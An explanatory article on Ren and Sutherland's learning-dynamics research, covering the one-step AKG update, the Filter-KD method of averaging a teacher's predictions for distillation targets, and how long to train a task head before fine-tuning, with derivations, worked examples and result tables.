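# Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland on learning paths and preparing task heads for fine-tuning

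## The two papers and the one-step update they share

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland study learning dynamics, which is how a neural network's outputs change from one training step to the next. Ren was Sutherland's doctoral student at the University of British Columbia from 2020 to 2025. Two of their joint papers, both from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), address practical problems. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), Ren, Guo and Sutherland asked where better training labels can come from when the supplied ones are poor. In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (2023), Ren, Bae and colleagues asked how to set up the last layers of a network before adapting it to a new task. Both papers are based on the same short formula, which estimates how one training step on one example changes the network's output on another.

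### Classifiers, training and fine-tuning

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this in two moves. It first computes one score per class, and these scores, the logits z, can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into the predicted probability vector q by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

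q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one logit therefore raises the probability of its class and takes probability from all the others.

Training needs a target for every input, usually a one-hot label, which is a vector with 1 for the class an annotator chose and 0 everywhere else. A loss function measures the mismatch between target and prediction. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the labelled class. A gradient step moves the network's weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the learning rate η controls how far. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

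One-hot labels can mislead, either because the annotator made a mistake or because the image is ambiguous. If a blurry picture is almost equally likely to show a plane or a ship, the true label distribution p* is spread over both classes, and no one-hot vector is close to it. Practitioners already knew that a second network often does better when it learns from a first network's predictions instead of the original labels. This technique, called knowledge distillation, can work even when the two networks have the same design and the same data. Ren, Guo and Sutherland wanted to know how the first network produces better targets when it had only the one-hot labels to learn from. An answer would be useful because these targets require no extra annotation.

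The 2023 paper is about fine-tuning pretrained networks. Pretraining fits a network to a large dataset, such as the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a new task, such as STL10, which has 5,000 training images in ten classes. Because the classes differ, practitioners keep the backbone, the pretrained layers that turn an input into a vector of features h, and attach a new task head, which turns h into logits. The new head usually starts with random weights, and its early errors feed back into the backbone and can spoil good features. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed training the head alone until it converges, then training everything together. Ren and his co-authors saw that if the head already fits the training labels perfectly, no errors remain to change the features, though the new task often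 requires some change. The practical question is how long to train the head first and what kind of head to use.

### Origins in iterated learning

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), collects this work and describes each author's contribution. The authors formulated the problem together on both papers. Sutherland brought in the neural tangent kernel, an existing theoretical tool, and Ren credits this with making the formula "more theoretically solid and interpretable". On the second paper, Shangmin Guo helped with the code, Wonho Bae did the image segmentation part, and Sutherland checked the derivations.

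This line of thought predates Ren's doctorate. During a master's degree at the University of Edinburgh in 2018–19, Ren worked with Simon Kirby, a linguist known for iterated learning. In that framework, each generation learns a language from the previous generation's output, and the language changes as it passes from learner to learner. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) replaced the human learners with neural networks. A speaker network described an object with a string of meaningless symbols, and a listener network had to pick that object from a set of candidates. They scored each language by how well similar messages matched similar objects. A perfectly structured language scored 1, and a version with its messages shuffled scored 0.21. Both networks learned the structured language faster.

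In hindsight, one detail of that experiment looks like a preview of the 2022 paper. When a speaker trained on a poorly structured language, its own messages first became more structured than the data and only later settled at the data's level. Ren first tried to explain the speed advantage with classical learning theory, which bounds how well a whole family of functions can generalise, but found that it did not capture the experimental results. So Ren turned to the much smaller question of how learning one example changes the prediction on another. The 2023 paper has the same origin, as Ren had pictured the backbone as a speaker, the head as a listener and the features as the message between them.

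### Deriving the update

Let u be the example on which the network takes a gradient step, and let o be an example, possibly the same one, whose prediction we observe before and after that step. The derivation has three stages.

The first concerns the weights w. Write J(u) for the table of derivatives of the logits at u, with one row per class and one column per weight. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is q(u) − target(u), a standard result. The chain rule carries this back to the weights, and since a gradient step goes downhill, the sign flips:

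w_new − w = η · J(u)ᵀ · (target(u) − q(u))

Next, the new weights change the logits at o. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (treating the network as a straight line near its current weights) gives

z_new(o) − z(o) ≈ J(o) · (w_new − w) = η · J(o) · J(u)ᵀ · (target(u) − q(u))

The product J(o) · J(u)ᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel K(o,u), a square matrix with one row and one column per class. Finally, the softmax converts the change in logits into a change in probabilities. Its own derivative at o is a matrix A(o), with entries q_i(1 − q_i) on the diagonal and −q_i·q_j elsewhere. Putting the stages together:

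q_new(o) − q(o) ≈ η · A(o) · K(o,u) · (target(u) − q(u))

Ren's thesis names this the AKG decomposition, with G for the gap between target and prediction.

The gap sets the direction of the change, towards the label of u, and its strength, which falls to zero once the prediction on u matches its target. K determines how strongly the change affects the prediction on o. It is large when the same weights affect both inputs in the same way, so it works as a measure of how similar the inputs are for this particular network at this point in its training. Ren illustrates this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the probability of "4" also rose for an image of a 9, while the prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

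A depends only on the current prediction for o. Its columns sum to zero, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Its overall size, measured by the sum of its diagonal entries, is 1 − Σq_i². With three classes, this is 0.67 when the prediction is uniform and about 0.04 when it is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Changing the logits has little effect on the probabilities when the prediction is confident, so a confident prediction changes slowly whatever example the network trains on. The thesis uses a different A from the 2022 paper because it tracks the logarithm of the probability. The diagonal entries of that A sum to the number of classes minus one at any level of confidence, so the slowdown need not appear in a plot of log-probabilities.

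The formula is an approximation, and Ren and colleagues show that its error grows with the square of the learning rate and the square of the size of J(u). The error is therefore small when steps are small and gradients stay bounded. Practitioners often keep gradients bounded by clipping them, which caps their size. Ren acknowledges in the thesis that the neglected terms may add up to something important over long runs, and leaves this to later work.

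### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and horse, and the network gives each class equal probability on both examples, so q(o) = q(u) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The label of u is cat. Suppose also that the learning rate times K is 0.3 times the identity matrix, so that changing the cat logit at u changes only the cat logit at o.

The gap is (1, 0, 0) minus (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). Multiplying by 0.3 gives the change in the logits at o, (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). At a uniform three-class prediction, A multiplies this vector by one third, which gives (0.067, −0.033, −0.033). The prediction on o moves to about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), although the network has taken no step on o. Applying the softmax exactly to the shifted logits gives 0.403 for cat, so the linear approximation adds very little error here.

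After more training, q(u) reaches (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the gap shrinks to (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), about 33 times smaller than before. If o is still undecided, another step on u adds roughly 0.002 to o's cat probability. If o has also reached (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), A has shrunk as well and the step adds less than 0.0002. Steps on examples the network has already fitted therefore have little effect on its predictions for their neighbours. An example whose label disagrees with its neighbours' labels still has a large gap, so steps on it keep moving predictions towards its own label. This change in which examples have the most influence produces the zig-zag path described in the 2022 paper.

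For fine-tuning, Ren and colleagues apply the same expansion one stage earlier, to the features h. With a step on a batch of N examples it becomes

h_new(o) − h(o) ≈ (η/N) · Σ_u K_h(o,u) · W(u)ᵀ · (target(u) − q(u))

Here K_h is the kernel of the backbone alone, and W(u) holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the features. If the head is a single linear layer, W is its weight matrix. A does not appear because the features come before the softmax. The gap remains, and it links the state of the head to how far the features can move, which the 2023 paper describes in terms of energy.

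### How steady is the kernel?

The formula holds for a single step, using the current K. Adding up thousands of steps is harder. One can compute A and the gap from the predictions, but K depends on every weight in the network and changes as they do. The reasoning in both papers therefore assumes that K changes slowly.

This is exactly true in the limit of infinite width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the hidden layers of a suitably initialised, fully connected network grow infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed limit and stays there throughout training. In that limit, the kernel is also a multiple of the identity across the outputs, which is the simplification used in the worked example.

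In ordinary networks the kernel does change, most of all early in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel while training image classifiers. It changed rapidly at first, and within three or four epochs it was about three times better than the initial kernel as a basis for learning the task. After that it kept changing at a steady rate. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes the idea of two separate phases, because on logarithmic scales the kernel's performance improves at about the same rate through most of training. The two sets of measurements are compatible, and on either interpretation the kernel changes less per epoch late in training than early, though slow changes can still add up over a long run.

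*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) provides evidence for a real plateau. It followed a vision transformer through 800 epochs. The kernel moved sharply towards its reference value in the first 50 epochs and looked almost unchanged from epoch 219 onwards. This is one run measured on ten training points, and even if we accept the result, it doesn't show that the kernel would be stable in a network trained from scratch for only a few dozen epochs.

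Fine-tuning suits the assumption better, because a pretrained backbone is past the turbulent early phase of training. Ren and colleagues checked this on 2,500 pairs of inputs and found that the kernel of a pretrained backbone changed much more slowly than that of a randomly initialised one. For language models, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the transformer is wide enough. It is harder to tell whether a given fine-tuning run falls in that regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points to earlier work that left the conditions open, and adds an explicit bias towards linear behaviour to measure how much of that behaviour remains.

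Ren's later thesis relies on a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, for instance in its ranking. On MNIST, about the first 30 epochs were messy and the size of the kernel kept changing considerably afterwards, but the order in which digits influenced one another stayed fairly stable. This is enough to argue which neighbours influence a prediction most, but not to calculate the final prediction.

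Ren acknowledges this tradeoff in the thesis, which contrasts "math-like" theory, which proves guarantees under stated assumptions, with "physics-like" theory, which builds approximate models to explain and predict what networks are observed to do. Ren places the thesis closer to the second. It also borrows terms from physics, describing the gap as a force shaped by K and A, and the learning path as the resulting motion. The 2023 paper includes a proof for a two-layer linear model but acknowledges that it offers no theoretical guarantee for the general case. Its argument there depends on whether the predicted trends appear in experiments.

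## Getting better training labels from a model's learning path

To apply the update formula to poor labels, Ren and colleagues needed a way to measure how good a label is. In the 2022 paper they used the distance between the training target and the true label distribution p*. They hypothesise that the smaller the average distance over the training examples, the better the trained network will generalise to new data.

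### What makes a target good

The distance is Euclidean. For the blurry picture of a plane or a ship, suppose p* is (0.5, 0.5, 0) over plane, ship and horse. The one-hot label for plane is 0.71 away from it. Label smoothing, a common remedy, mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution. With a weight of 0.1 on the uniform part, the target becomes (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) and the distance falls only to 0.64. A teacher network that predicts (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) is 0.19 away. For a clear picture with p* = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), smoothing raises the distance from 0.02 to 0.06. Unlike smoothing, a teacher can correct each example by a different amount.

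The hypothesis has a theoretical basis in Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical perspective on distillation*, who argued that an ideal teacher, one that supplies p* itself, lowers the variance of the student's training objective. Ren and colleagues adapted a bound from that work. Let R be a predictor's true expected loss, and R_target the average loss measured on N training examples with the chosen targets. Then

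E[(R_target − R)²] ≤ (1/N) · Var[target(x)ᵀ L(x)] + ℓ² · C · (E‖target(x) − p*(x)‖)²

Here L(x) lists the loss for each possible label, ℓ is the largest loss allowed, and C is the number of classes. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. With plenty of data, the distance to p* therefore determines how closely the training loss is guaranteed to track the true loss.

The bound gives weaker support than it may seem. It requires a capped loss, and cross-entropy has no cap unless predicted probabilities stay above some positive minimum. It also applies to a predictor fixed in advance, while training chooses the predictor using the same data. Finally, a large distance between the labels and p* allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if annotators draw one-hot labels from p*, each label on an ambiguous image is far from p*, but the errors cancel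 over many images and the measured loss is still unbiased.

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues that the account by Menon and colleagues doesn't explain why minimising this kind of loss should make the student more accurate. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) comes closer to an explanation by bounding the student's generalisation in terms of the teacher's squared error against the true probabilities. Either way, the most accurate teacher need not be the best one, because accuracy depends only on which class the teacher ranks first. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, draws the same conclusion from Menon and colleagues.

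Ren and colleagues tested the hypothesis on synthetic data, where they could calculate p* exactly. They drew 100,000 points from three overlapping Gaussian clusters in 30 dimensions, one cluster per class, and kept 5,000 for training. They then added random noise of different sizes to p* and trained a small network on the resulting targets, repeating this 200 times. The targets' distance from p* had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93 with test accuracy and 0.90 with calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Both correlations are strong, but every target was p* plus independent noise, so distance measured only the amount of noise. A real teacher's errors may be more systematic, and the experiment doesn't show how much those would hurt accuracy or calibration.

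### The zig-zag path

In the same synthetic experiment, an early-stopped teacher gave better targets than one trained to convergence. To find out why, Ren and colleagues examined the learning paths of individual examples. They sorted the examples by base difficulty, the distance between the one-hot label and p*.

- An easy example has a p* close to its label, like a clear picture of a plane labelled "plane". Its prediction goes almost straight to the label.
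- A medium example lies near a class boundary, like a plane that could pass for a ship. Its prediction drifts a little towards p* on the way to the label.
- A hard example has a label that p* makes unlikely, like a horse labelled "plane". Its prediction first approaches p*, then turns and heads for the wrong label, which gives the path its zig-zag shape.

The update formula explains the turn. In each epoch, a hard example receives one update from its own label and many from other examples. Similar examples have the largest effect because their kernel values are large. Suppose the mislabelled horse has ten similar neighbours, all correctly labelled "horse", and a step on each has one fifth of the effect of a step on the image itself. With three classes and uniform initial predictions, the gap between label and prediction on each labelled class is 0.67. Over one epoch, the neighbours push the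 prediction towards "horse" with a total strength of 10 × 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 1.33, while the image's own label pushes it towards "plane" with a strength of 0.67, so the prediction moves towards "horse".

Later, the network gives each neighbour a probability of 0.98 for "horse", so their combined push falls to 10 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The gap on the mislabelled image has grown by then. If the network gives that image a probability of only 0.05 for "plane", the push from its own label is 0.95, which turns the prediction towards "plane".

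This argument assumes that similar inputs have labels that average out near p*, and that the network's measure of similarity, its kernel, correctly identifies which inputs are similar. The second assumption is less certain early in training, when the kernel is changing fastest.

To check that the pattern was typical, the authors computed a zig-zag score for every example. For each class except the label, they added up the probability that the network gave to that class throughout training. The largest total was the example's score. The score rose with base difficulty in four synthetic datasets.

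For real images, Ren and coauthors trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Predictions were noisier, and those for a hard image jumped around so much from batch to batch that no path was visible. An exponential moving average, which blends each new prediction into a running average of the old ones, revealed the zig-zag. In the thesis, Ren shows similar smoothed paths for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for a recurrent network that classifies news articles.

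### Filter-KD

The smoothed path is useful for more than plotting. If it passes closer to p* than the label does, its values can serve as training targets. Filter-KD, the method Ren and colleagues built on this idea, has four steps:

1. Make a table with one row per training example and one column per class, and fill it with the untrained teacher's predictions.
2. Train the teacher on the one-hot labels as usual. When an example comes up, once per epoch, replace its row with 0.95 times the old row plus 0.05 times the teacher's current prediction.
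3. After each epoch, check the teacher on a separate validation set and stop when its accuracy there no longer improves.
4. Train a new student network with the rows of the table as its targets.

The 0.05 is the smoothing factor α. With α = 1, the table holds only the latest predictions, and the procedure becomes ordinary distillation from an early-stopped teacher.

A single early-stopped snapshot is a noisier source of targets because it records every example's prediction at the same epoch, even if that prediction has just jumped. With α = 0.05, the weight of an old prediction halves about every 13 or 14 epochs, so each row averages predictions over many epochs. If the noise were independent across epochs, this averaging would cut its variance to about one fortieth. It probably isn't, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

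In a search on CIFAR-100, student accuracy was between 79.5% and 80.0% for values of α from 0.01 to 0.2. It dropped to 78.5% at 0.5, almost the same as with no averaging. The exact value of α therefore matters little as long as the average covers many epochs.

The main drawback is the memory the table needs. For the 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, it would hold 1.28 billion numbers, or about 5 gigabytes at standard precision. Training also takes slightly longer. The authors tried averaging the teacher's weights instead, which needs only one extra copy of the network. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network reached its final accuracy sooner, but students trained with it did worse than students trained with the table.

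### Results

The most direct test of label correction used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 of its 50,000 training labels flipped at random to a wrong class. For these images, an untrained network's top prediction matches the original label about 10% of the time by chance. The match rate was around 70% at the early stopping point and over 80% for the averaged predictions. By epoch 400 it was zero, because the network had memorised every wrong label.

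The student experiments compared four kinds of target. Those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used ResNet18 for both teacher and student, kept the original labels, and averaged scores over five runs. Those on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, used training data with 20% of the labels deliberately flipped.

| Targets | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error | TinyImageNet accuracy, 20% noise |
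|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 95.34% | 0.026 | 78.07% | 0.053 | 30.52% |
| Fully trained teacher | 95.39% | 0.027 | 78.40% | 0.061 | – |
| Early-stopped teacher | 95.42% | 0.027 | 78.83% | 0.067 | 36.55% |
| Filter-KD | 95.63% | 0.007 | 80.09% | 0.029 | 40.81% |

These scores are from 2022 and come from modest networks, so the differences between methods now matter more than the scores themselves. On CIFAR-100, the worst Filter-KD run (79.87%) beat the best run of any other method (78.97%). On clean CIFAR-10, Filter-KD gained only 0.3 points over one-hot training, and the best early-stopped run beat one of the five Filter-KD runs and tied with another. On TinyImageNet, Filter-KD was ahead at every noise level tried, including zero, but the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. The spread would have been useful because one-hot accuracy falls abruptly from 52.02% at 10%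 noise to 30.52% at 20%.

Filter-KD also helped when the teacher and student had different designs. With EfficientNet-B1 as the teacher, a ResNet18 student reached 83.03% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.16% from early-stopped distillation and 78.09% from one-hot labels.

The experiments also varied the share of flipped CIFAR labels from 0 to 80%. The benefit was small at low noise, where there is little to correct. It also shrank at very high noise, with results approaching those of one-hot training, because the labels of an example's neighbours had become unreliable too.

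The calibration results fit the hypothesis less well. In the synthetic experiment, targets closer to p* improved both accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-100, ordinary and early-stopped distillation gave higher accuracy than one-hot training but worse calibration. Either the distillation targets were no closer to p* than the one-hot labels, or something other than closeness raised accuracy.

Ren and colleagues accept that better labels are only part of why distillation works, and that Filter-KD may help for other reasons too, especially on clean data. Another possible factor is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities. Distillation usually applies temperature to both teacher and student, which changes the targets and how easily the student learns from them. Ren and colleagues fixed it at 1 in the self-distillation comparison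 so that only the targets would differ. In a separate search, values of 1 and 2 mostly worked best. At 10, Filter-KD did worse than one-hot training in two of three CIFAR-10 runs.

Nobody knows p* for real photographs, so nobody can check the distance to it directly. The flipped-label test shows whether the top class is right, which is a weaker condition than being close to p*. The closest substitute for p* is CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of 10,000 images. Before overfitting began, the averaged predictions were closer to these human distributions than the raw predictions. The difference was small on average and larger for the hardest images.

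### Earlier work on the same pattern

After finishing their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues found that others had already studied nearly the same problem. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) describes early learning followed by memorisation, and proves that it happens in a simple case, where a linear classifier separates two Gaussian clusters and a fraction of the labels are replaced at random. At first the gap between prediction and label is about the same size for every example, and since most labels are right, the gradient points towards the correct separator. The gaps then shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones, until the mislabelled ones dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them. The zig-zag argument in the 2022 paper describes the same mechanism but does not prove it.

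Liu and colleagues instead trained a single network and kept a running average t of its predictions for each example. To the cross-entropy loss they added the term λ · log(1 − q·t), which falls when the current prediction q agrees with the average. This cancels much of a wrong label's effect on training and keeps correctly labelled examples influential for longer. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 68.3%. Lang Huang and colleagues proposed another variant in 2020, which Ren and colleagues describe as switching between the usual loss and one based on a running average. Filter-KD doesn't change how the teacher is trained and uses the average only to train the student. The 2022 paper discusses these differences but doesn't test Filter-KD against either method, so it gives no reason to prefer Filter-KD when labels are noisy. Its more distinctive contribution is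 its work on clean datasets, where the problem is ambiguity.

Averaging predictions is older than all three methods. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) traces it to temporal ensembling, which Samuli Laine and Timo Aila introduced in 2016. The finding that averaged weights are a poor substitute for averaged predictions may not hold generally. When Liu and colleagues computed their targets from a weight-averaged network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise rose from 72.5% to 76.5%.

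### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Early learning is still a working assumption in research on noisy labels. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many current algorithms are built on one form of it, the rule that examples with a consistently small loss are probably labelled correctly. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops the fixed kernel of earlier theory and analyses networks whose features change during training. It finds that these networks also fit the clean examples first and then overfit the noisy ones.

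Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured when a small fully connected network memorises wrong labels. They replaced a share of the MNIST labels with random wrong digits and trained the network ten times at each noise level. After five epochs, it predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. It began memorising the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and had memorised 96% to 98% of them by epoch 200.

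The result at 80% noise is less surprising than it sounds, because the true digit is still the most common label among an image's neighbours. It keeps 20% of the labels in a class, while the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine digits, with about 9% each. The authors also tried noise that always moves a label to the next digit. At a rate of 40%, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the corrupted images after a single epoch. Almost all of these errors came from a general tendency to confuse the two digits, regardless of which images had been corrupted. This is expected from the neighbour argument, since if the neighbours' labels are wrong in a consistent way, their average is wrong too. People often make labelling mistakes of this kind, which limits how much a learning path can repair.

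In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found the reverse order. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, with a share of the answers replaced at random. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. This may be partly because two sums that share one number look alike to the network but always have different answers, so learning one doesn't help with the other. However, Liu and Lu report a similar order on MNIST, where similar images do share labels. They attribute the order to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset and a noisy example can contribute a larger gradient than a clean one. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256, though batch size was not the only difference between the two set-ups.

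There is less evidence about using averaged predictions as targets. *VISTA* (2026) compares several ways for a network to learn from its own earlier outputs. The strongest existing method was PS-KD, which *VISTA* describes as a uniform average of past predictions. But *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* describes PS-KD as using only the previous epoch's predictions. If the second description is right, the result supports learning from past predictions in general, but gives little evidence on whether a long average like Filter-KD's is the best way to do it.

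## Deciding how long to train the task head before fine-tuning

The longer a new task head trains alone, the smaller the errors that later change the backbone's features.

### Full convergence or an earlier stop

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that starting fine-tuning with a random head can do lasting harm. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a linear head, on ten image benchmarks that include a second test set from a shifted distribution. Fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted data (59% against 66%).

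Their explanation is that a gradient step in a linear backbone changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head adapts to the changed features and then fits poorly with the features of unfamiliar inputs, which have changed much less. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for two-layer linear networks, neither a tiny learning rate nor stopping fine-tuning early prevents this. Training the head to convergence before fine-tuning the whole network does help. In their experiments, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, and the features changed 10 to 100 times less.

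The argument assumes that the pretrained features are already close to ideal for the new task. Kumar and colleagues noted that with a weaker backbone, fine-tuning could beat linear probing even on shifted data. Ren and colleagues begin with cases like this, where the features need to change, so they stop training the head after τ epochs, before it converges.

The two recommendations serve partly different goals. Training the head to full convergence mainly helped on shifted data, whereas the 2023 paper reports accuracy on the new task's own data. Its results therefore don't show whether stopping earlier would keep the 10-point advantage.

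### Kernel, direction and energy

The feature update from the first section is the product of three factors. One is the backbone's kernel, which changes slowly during fine-tuning, so the 2023 paper focuses on the other two. One of these, W(u)ᵀ, depends on the head and sets the direction in which an error pushes the features. The other is the gap between target and prediction, which supplies the energy.

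Average initial energy is the mean length of that gap over the training examples when fine-tuning begins. With ten classes, a uniform prediction is 0.95 away from its one-hot label. A prediction that gives the label 90% and spreads the rest evenly is only 0.11 away. Longer probing therefore usually means less energy. Ren and colleagues derive the bound

average ‖h_T − h_0‖ ≤ c · (average initial energy), with c = η · T · C₁ · C₂

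where T is the number of fine-tuning steps, C₁ is a cap on the size of the kernel and C₂ is a cap on the size of the head. The derivation assumes a linear head and a kernel that stays fixed during fine-tuning. It also assumes that the gap never grows beyond its initial value, and then counts that initial value at every step. As a result, the bound keeps rising with T even after the network has fitted the data. The authors acknowledge that it is loose. It is also one-sided, since low energy limits how far the features can move but high energy doesn't force them to move far.

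The bound doesn't account for changes in direction. A random head changes quickly at the start of fine-tuning, so it may push a feature one way and then another. Ren and colleagues tracked this through the size of the head's gradient. Without probing, the direction changed sharply in the early steps, while after 1,024 epochs of probing it hardly changed.

They also checked whether different probing lengths lead to different features. They fine-tuned a small MNIST network after each of seven probing lengths (τ), then paired every backbone with every head, without further training. Heads from other runs did badly on the two backbones with the least probing. Swapping heads made little difference among the backbones with longer probing.

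### Stretching and turning in a linear model

A large distance between old and new features could mean that the vectors have grown longer or that they have turned. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues analysed a linear model with squared-error loss, where the features are h = B·x and the output is v·h. If the kernel K of the whole model stays fixed, training ends at

B_T = B_0 + (∂f/∂B)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · (Y − f)

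where f is the vector of outputs at the start of fine-tuning and Y the vector of targets. Suppose f moves from Y towards zero, which raises the energy. The distance between old and new features then grows throughout. Their dot product rises until f = ½Y and falls afterwards. The length of the new features also rises and falls, but it peaks later, when f is somewhere between ½Y and zero. The theory gives no general rule for the angle between old and new features, though in experiments it usually widens.

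A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the pattern. Take one input x = 1 with target 1 and backbone weights (1, 0), so the initial feature is (1, 0). Give the head length 1 and weights (f, √(1−f²)), so the initial output is f. The kernel is 2, and linearised training ends at

h = (1 + f(1−f)/2, √(1−f²)·(1−f)/2)

| Initial output f | Squared distance moved | Dot product with old feature | Squared length | Angle turned |
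|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 1/2 | 0.063 | 1.125 | 1.313 | 11° |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 1.333 | 16° |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 27° |

At f = 1/2 the feature is 15% longer and has turned only a little. At f = 0 it has turned more than twice as far and is shorter than at f = 1/2. Ren and colleagues argue that a new task often needs mild stretching, because it can separate overlapping classes while keeping most of the structure from pretraining.

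The proof has a gap. It treats K as constant while f varies, but K includes the squared length of the head, and probing changes that length. The example avoids the problem only because it fixes the head's length at 1.

One lemma in the paper's appendix also appears to contain a slip. The calculation of the features' length uses gradients with respect to the backbone, but the lemma substitutes gradients with respect to the head, so it places the peak in length near zero when the backbone's weights are much larger than the head's, and near ½Y in the opposite case. Using the backbone gradients swaps these two limits. In the example, a head of length s puts the peak at f = 1/(2 + s²), so lengthening the head from 1 to 3 moves the peak toward zero, from 1/3 to 1/11. The slip doesn't affect the order of the stages.

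Experiments with several architectures and datasets broadly followed the predicted trends. The clearest exceptions came from backbones pretrained on unlabelled images with BYOL or SimCLR. In some of those runs, the dot product became so large that the rise and fall was hard to see.

### Sweeping τ

The theory doesn't say how much energy a given task needs, so the basic procedure is a search:

1. Attach a linear head to the pretrained backbone and train the head alone for τ epochs, trying τ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 200.
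2. From each starting point, fine-tune the whole network.
3. Keep the τ that gives the highest validation accuracy after fine-tuning.

The head's own accuracy can't replace the second step, because the best τ usually comes before that accuracy levels off. In one set of experiments in Ren's thesis, which fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 on STL10, heads stopped at roughly 85% accuracy often gave better results than converged ones. The main drawback of the procedure is that it requires a full fine-tuning run for every value of τ.

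The 2023 paper reports test accuracy for ten combinations of backbone and task. In the table below, MoCo is another method for pretraining on unlabelled images, Flowers102 has 102 kinds of flower, and Tox21 is about the toxicity of molecules. "Head accuracy" is training accuracy after long probing. All figures are percentages.

| New task | Pretraining | Head accuracy | No probing | 200 epochs | Chosen τ | 200 epochs, smoothed labels |
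|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | ImageNet, MoCo | 59.71 | 76.95 | 84.88 | 86.83 | 86.95 |
| Flowers102 | ImageNet, labels | 85.83 | 91.30 | 91.65 | 92.30 | 92.75 |
| Flowers102 | CIFAR-10 | 7.03 | 60.71 | 43.97 | 63.71 | 42.30 |
| STL10 | ImageNet, MoCo | 91.89 | 96.14 | 96.36 | 96.75 | 96.64 |
| STL10 | ImageNet, labels | 96.29 | 97.45 | 97.37 | 97.70 | 97.96 |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 75.18 | 86.81 | 84.78 | 87.74 | 85.91 |
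| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, MoCo | 56.40 | 80.43 | 83.74 | 83.81 | 83.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, labels | 62.71 | 84.74 | 84.35 | 84.97 | 85.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 11.74 | 65.61 | 63.99 | 65.97 | 65.24 |
| Tox21 | Other molecules | 79.12 | 81.27 | 79.67 | 83.26 | 83.85 |

The chosen τ beats both extremes in all ten rows. These wins are real evidence because they come from separate test data. On the validation data used to choose τ, it could not have done worse than either extreme, because the sweep includes both. If τ made no difference, the chosen run would beat both extremes on test data at most about one time in three.

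The size of the benefit is less certain because the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. In seven of the ten rows, the gain over the better of no probing and long probing is less than one percentage point. The smallest gain, from 83.74% to 83.81%, is about seven of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images. The largest gain in the table, from 43.97% to 63.71%, is relative to long probing, but fine-tuning with no probing reached 60.71%.

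That same row is hard to explain with energy alone. After long probing, the head still misclassified 93% of the training images, so plenty of energy remained for the features to adapt. Yet final accuracy was almost 17 points lower than with no probing. Something else about the trained head, such as its direction or size, must have lowered the accuracy.

### Smoothed labels, larger heads and fresh layers

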